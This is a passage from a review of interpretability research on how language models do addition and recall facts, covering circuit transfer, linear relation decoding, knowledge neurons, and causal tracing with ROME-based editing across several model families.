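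Addition circuits transfer better, but the evidence is limited to one model, the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, and five pairs of variants. The variants include "10+50=", "10+30+20=" and three wordings of a question about a sum. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than the expected random variation. For addition, that variation was only 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points, so even a fairly small drop counted as a failure.

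A circuit for longer sums may also include the one for shorter sums. The researchers mixed prompts that add two numbers with prompts that add three, then grouped the prompts automatically by which connections mattered most for each. The circuit for the three-number group worked on both kinds of sum, but the circuit for the two-number group worked only on two-number sums. This would make sense if the model needs an extra step to add the third number.

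Rai and colleagues propose this grouping to avoid averaging over different mechanisms, which can make a high score misleading. They searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and box questions, and its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit thus seems to combine two mechanisms, which can't be seen from its faithfulness alone. The same could happen within addition if a model handled some sums differently from others.

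The grouping does not yet reliably show where the boundaries are. It separated the variants in all seven cases where neither circuit transferred, but in the other cases it didn't consistently reveal more structure than random grouping did.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues from the effects of rewording that circuits depend so much on the prompt's template that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. It suggests defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, but adds that there is no principled way yet to identify those prompts.

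But two different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour without error, so a search may return different ones even if the model works the same way. In one case it describes, a circuit for naming the recipient of a gift kept all its components on new prompts and only gained extra input connections.

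Addition may work similarly. The circuits that Rai and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues compared treat each MLP layer as a single component. Comparing them can show that the numbers reach layer 18 by different routes, but not whether the same 28 neurons add them there. So a change in the circuit doesn't rule out reuse of the addition neurons, and different neurons within a layer could do the addition even if the circuit stays the same. Researchers would have to run the neuron tests and the circuit tests on the same prompts to distinguish these possibilities.

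### Longer numbers

Most of these tests also leave out numbers that take more than one token. Naganna and colleagues chose Llama models because they have a single token for every whole number up to 999. Rai and colleagues did not test addition in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5, which were inaccurate at it and split many numbers into several tokens. Kisako and colleagues included models that write one digit at a time, but their main results cover only the first token of the answer. When they scored whole answers in Qwen3-8B, the pattern for calculations written in number words changed little.

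The Gemma 4 study covers two-token answers, but it examines how the model holds a result, not the neurons that compute it. None of these tests involves sums like the ten-digit ones that Wen and colleagues used, where a model has to add again for every digit and get each carry right. If the neurons that add two digits in Qwen3-4B's bare sums also did so at every position of a ten-digit sum, the model would be reusing them within a single answer, though it might still need a separate circuit for the carries.

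## Do the fact-retrieval findings hold for other facts, wordings and models?

Much of the detailed work on fact recall relies on older models and a few convenient relations, such as an athlete's sport. The same recall steps might not apply to the name of a company's chief executive, to a rephrased question or to a newer model.

### One formula for a whole relation

If early layers add a subject's attributes to its vector, as the three-stage account claims, the model then only has to extract the right one. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether this step is simple enough for one formula to cover every subject of a relation:

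o ≈ βWs + b

Here, s is the residual stream at the subject's last token, partway through the network, and o is the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, so the same W and b for "plays the instrument" should lead from Miles Davis to "trumpet" and from Cat Stevens to "guitar".

The researchers calculated W without training, by measuring how tiny changes in s affect o on eight examples and averaging the results. The term b is the average of o − Ws on the same examples. The number β, which is greater than 1, corrects for W's tendency to underestimate how far o moves.

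Their 47 relations covered facts, common sense, word forms and stereotypes, such as the gender people associate with a job. They worked mainly with GPT-J and kept only the examples it answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the formula predicted the same first token as the model for most subjects. The formula did badly when they applied it to the subject's starting vector, before any layer had enriched that vector. This supports the first stage of the account.

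The formula failed most clearly when the answers were names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

To check whether the model uses this linear structure, they ran the formula backwards. The change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar" is

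Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o′ is the final vector for a guitarist. They added Δs to the vector for Miles Davis and checked whether the model now answered "guitar". With settings chosen to make such edits work best, the edits succeeded more often than the formula predicted answers for almost every relation. The two success rates also rose and fell together across relations, with a correlation of 0.84.

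### Why some relations fit and others don't

The same contrast appears in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that the formula matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They argue that the difference depends mainly on what information a subject's name activates in the model before the prompt specifies which fact to retrieve.

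To measure this, the researchers adapted the J-lens to read which words the model is ready to output after a neutral prompt such as "France is known for". The linear formula worked better when the model's eventual answer ranked higher in this readout. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation was 0.74 in OLMo and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. In OLMo, the frequency of the answers in the training text was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.57.

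This explanation works well for fathers, whom the model mentioned for only 11% of the people it wrote freely about. It works less well for capitals, which the model mentioned for only 29% of countries even though the formula extracts them reliably. The set of possible answers also matters. A formula can do well on the gender of a first name because there are only two possible answers, even though no name is "known for" its gender.

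Some scores are misleading because these studies check only the first token. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university people attended, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the formula could match it without identifying a particular university. Other failures begin with the person's name. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token in the readout was the start of "whistleblower" or a related word, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. In such cases, the model may have retrieved facts about the wrong subject, so the failure is weak evidence about how it extracts facts.

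Even where the formula works, it may not be specific to its relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) trained similar formulas and applied each one to the subjects of other relations. In GPT-J, the formulas for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, each scoring about 0.65 on any of the three. That isn't a high score when there are so few possible answers, but formulas for relations whose answer is a country also worked on one another's subjects. The researchers conclude that the formulas extract broad properties, such as country or gender.

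Rohweder and colleagues found something similar when they tested the parts of the formula on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The formula for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of them. It also got 12 right when they replaced its subject part, βWs, with the one from the formula for largest cities, but none when they used b alone. The subject part therefore seems to carry information about the country that is useful for either question, while b determines the kind of answer. This resembles the additive account of recall.

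### Other wordings of the same fact

A subject's vector can keep an attribute even when the wording leads the model to say something else. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that twice stated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model put the true answer first only 2% of the time. The linear formula, applied to the subject's last mention, put it first 54% of the time. The misleading text evidently affected the model's final choice more than its retrieval of the fact.

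In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) used a different linear test on four datasets. The results varied between models and layers, and rewording the relation in the prompt affected the results to different degrees. A formula that works for "plays the instrument" may therefore work less well when the same question is worded differently.

A stronger claim is that particular neurons hold a fact however the prompt expresses it. Dai and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and called them knowledge neurons. According to Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, the proposal traces each fact to between two and five MLP neurons. The method gives each neuron the score

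score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ

where w is the neuron's normal activity and P′ is the slope of the right answer's probability as that activity changes. The integral adds up the slope from zero activity to w, so the score equals P(w) − P(0), the probability that would be lost if the neuron were off.

Niu and colleagues' version keeps neurons that reach at least 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts, then adjusts the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remain. This procedure therefore ensures that the selected neurons are few and somewhat robust to rewording.

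Niu and colleagues applied this method to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. Using 1,000 pairs of sentences, they found one neuron with a high score for both "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word BERT ranked first. They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge.

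The result shows that the method isn't specific to facts, but the neurons it finds for a fact could still matter to that fact, since the same layers could store both facts and grammar. The weak effect of suppressing these neurons is a more serious problem for the claim that a handful of neurons contain a fact.

### Editing a fact where it seems to be

If a model stores a fact in a particular place, changing the weights there should change the fact it recalls. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a method for finding that place, and ROME (rank-one model editing), a method for changing the weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether causal tracing helps in choosing which weights to edit.

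Meng and colleagues illustrate causal tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", after which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. They then repeat the noisy run but restore the original activity at one token in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability rises to 0.4, the restored activity contained much of the information that the noise had destroyed. They found the largest average effects in fairly early MLP layers and chose layer 6 of GPT-J as the default for editing.

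ROME treats this MLP layer as a key-value memory. Let a be the list of neuron activities at the subject, and let D be the matrix whose columns are the vectors those neurons write, so that the layer's output is Da. The editor looks for an output v\* that would make the model give a new answer, such as "Rome". In simplified form, the edit is

D′ = D + (v\* − Da)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

With the new weights, the activities a produce exactly v\*. The output for another subject, with activities a′, shifts by the same change multiplied by (a·a′)/(a·a), so if that ratio is 5%, it shifts by 5% of the change. ROME uses statistics about other subjects to keep these side effects small.

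Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each one at nine layers. Many facts had their largest tracing effects well away from layer 6, in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Each edit's score was the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in these scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

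These percentages need some care because ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to explain. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. And if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer can't show that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and four variants of the task. Tracing predicted editing success best in a variant designed to resemble tracing, with noise added to the subject, but even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than tracing did.

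One possible defence of localisation is that tracing finds the activity that carries information about a fact, while editing finds weights that can override it, and the two locations could differ. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable method that has given insight into how models store facts. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step that the computation needs, even if the fact isn't stored there. This would fit their finding that recall takes several layers, but it fits less well with ROME's success as late as layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J, because the main paths they traced in Llama and Qwen usually ended much earlier. Editing the same fact in layers on and off its path would test their explanation.

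### Does an edited fact spread?

One changed answer is weak evidence that an edit has changed the model's knowledge. Niu and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues (2023), who found that edits carried over to simple paraphrases about 90% of the time but to consequences of the new fact only about 50% of the time. For example, if an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also give Boston rather than Dublin as the city where he studied.

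The editing may not be the only reason for the lower figure, because the question about Boston takes two hops. A fair comparison would ask the unedited model, in the same way, which city Trinity College is in. An edit to Humphrey's university changes one association and leaves the rest of his vector mostly unchanged, whereas the swap of France for China replaced a whole country in the model's activity.

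Niu and colleagues added two stricter tests. An edit should carry over to synonyms, so an edit about what a dentist treats should apply to both "toothache" and "tooth pain". It should also work in reverse, so if an edit changes the model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, its answer for the country whose capital is Rome should become Canada. Existing methods, including ROME, did even worse on these tests than on tests of an edit's consequences.

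A one-way lookup would be expected to fail in reverse, because a neuron that reads "Canada" and writes "Ottawa" doesn't necessarily do the opposite. ROME changes what the layer writes for Canada, but a question that begins with the city Rome needs an attribute in Rome's vector. A model could still recall many facts in both directions if its training text stated them both ways, with a separate entry for each direction. On this reading, the failure is evidence against calling a single entry "knowledge", but it is compatible with the key-value account.

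However, edits are artificial, and facts that a model learns in training may be less tied to one order. A more direct test is to train a model on a fact in one order only, then ask for it in the reverse order.

### Other sizes and families of model

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) looked for the same steps in OPT-1.3B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of GPT-2. They tested recall of the capitals of countries and the developers of products. For capitals, they combined 15 countries with 15 wordings to make 225 prompts.

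In GPT-2 Small, two attention heads bring the country's name to the last position. Later MLP layers amplify the name and turn "France" into "Paris". One of the heads works mainly on prompts about countries, and its weights alone can also map a country to its capital. The other head is active in many tasks. Lv and colleagues report that the same steps generally occur in all five models and for both kinds of fact, and that the last layer always lowers the right answer's score.

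In the three-stage account, the lookup happens before attention extracts the answer, but here part of it happens after attention has moved the name. A model could do both, so two studies can each find a procedure that is consistent across models and still place the lookup at different points.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found differences between model families in a larger comparison, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They ran causal tracing on 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, using 100 facts that the model completed correctly. At the subject's last token, restoring early MLP layers helped most in the GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

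They next measured how much of the restored probability disappeared when they corrupted one component again, choosing the layers where its effect was most concentrated:

| Model | Loss from corrupting attention | Loss from corrupting MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | about 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLP layers matter most in all four. Choe and colleagues discount the low figures for attention because information can bypass a corrupted attention layer. In a third experiment, they set the output of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and measured enrichment there, much as Geva and colleagues had done. Blocking early attention substantially reduced enrichment in the Qwen-based models, and they conclude that these models recall facts more through attention than through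 MLP layers.

A drop in recall after blocking early attention doesn't establish that attention stores the fact, because early attention also assembles the name, as when it brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Without it, the MLP layers may receive only a surname and fail to retrieve the fact even if they store it. Blocking attention only after it has assembled the name would distinguish between attention storing the fact and only assembling the name. The pattern across model families also has exceptions. Llama 3.2 3B behaved like the Qwen models in the third experiment, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

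### Why facts generalise differently from sums

Christ and colleagues made a rare direct comparison of facts and arithmetic. They trained a compact network to produce the linear formula for a relation from a vector describing that relation. In one test, the relations were arithmetic operations such as "number plus 6" and "number times 9". After training on three quarters of them, the network produced formulas for the rest that gave the right answer 96% of the time on average. With factual relations, it succeeded only when a new relation was so similar to one from training that their formulas were interchangeable.

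The arithmetic test was easier in one respect, because its relations were much more alike. "Plus 6" lies between "plus 5" and "plus 7", but nothing comparable lies between a country's capital and its currency. Still, this reflects a real difference between arithmetic and factual recall. One table of digit pairs serves every addition, so finding that a new kind of sum uses the same neurons is evidence that the mechanism is general.

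Some parts of recall are also useful for many facts, such as features for France and heads that handle countries, but we wouldn't expect the entry that links one subject to one attribute to be active for another subject. The neurons that link Michael Jordan to basketball may do nothing for Tim Duncan, even if the model recalls both players' sport through the same steps. Researchers testing an account of recall therefore have to repeat the search on new facts and see whether the same steps appear in the same order, probably with different neurons.
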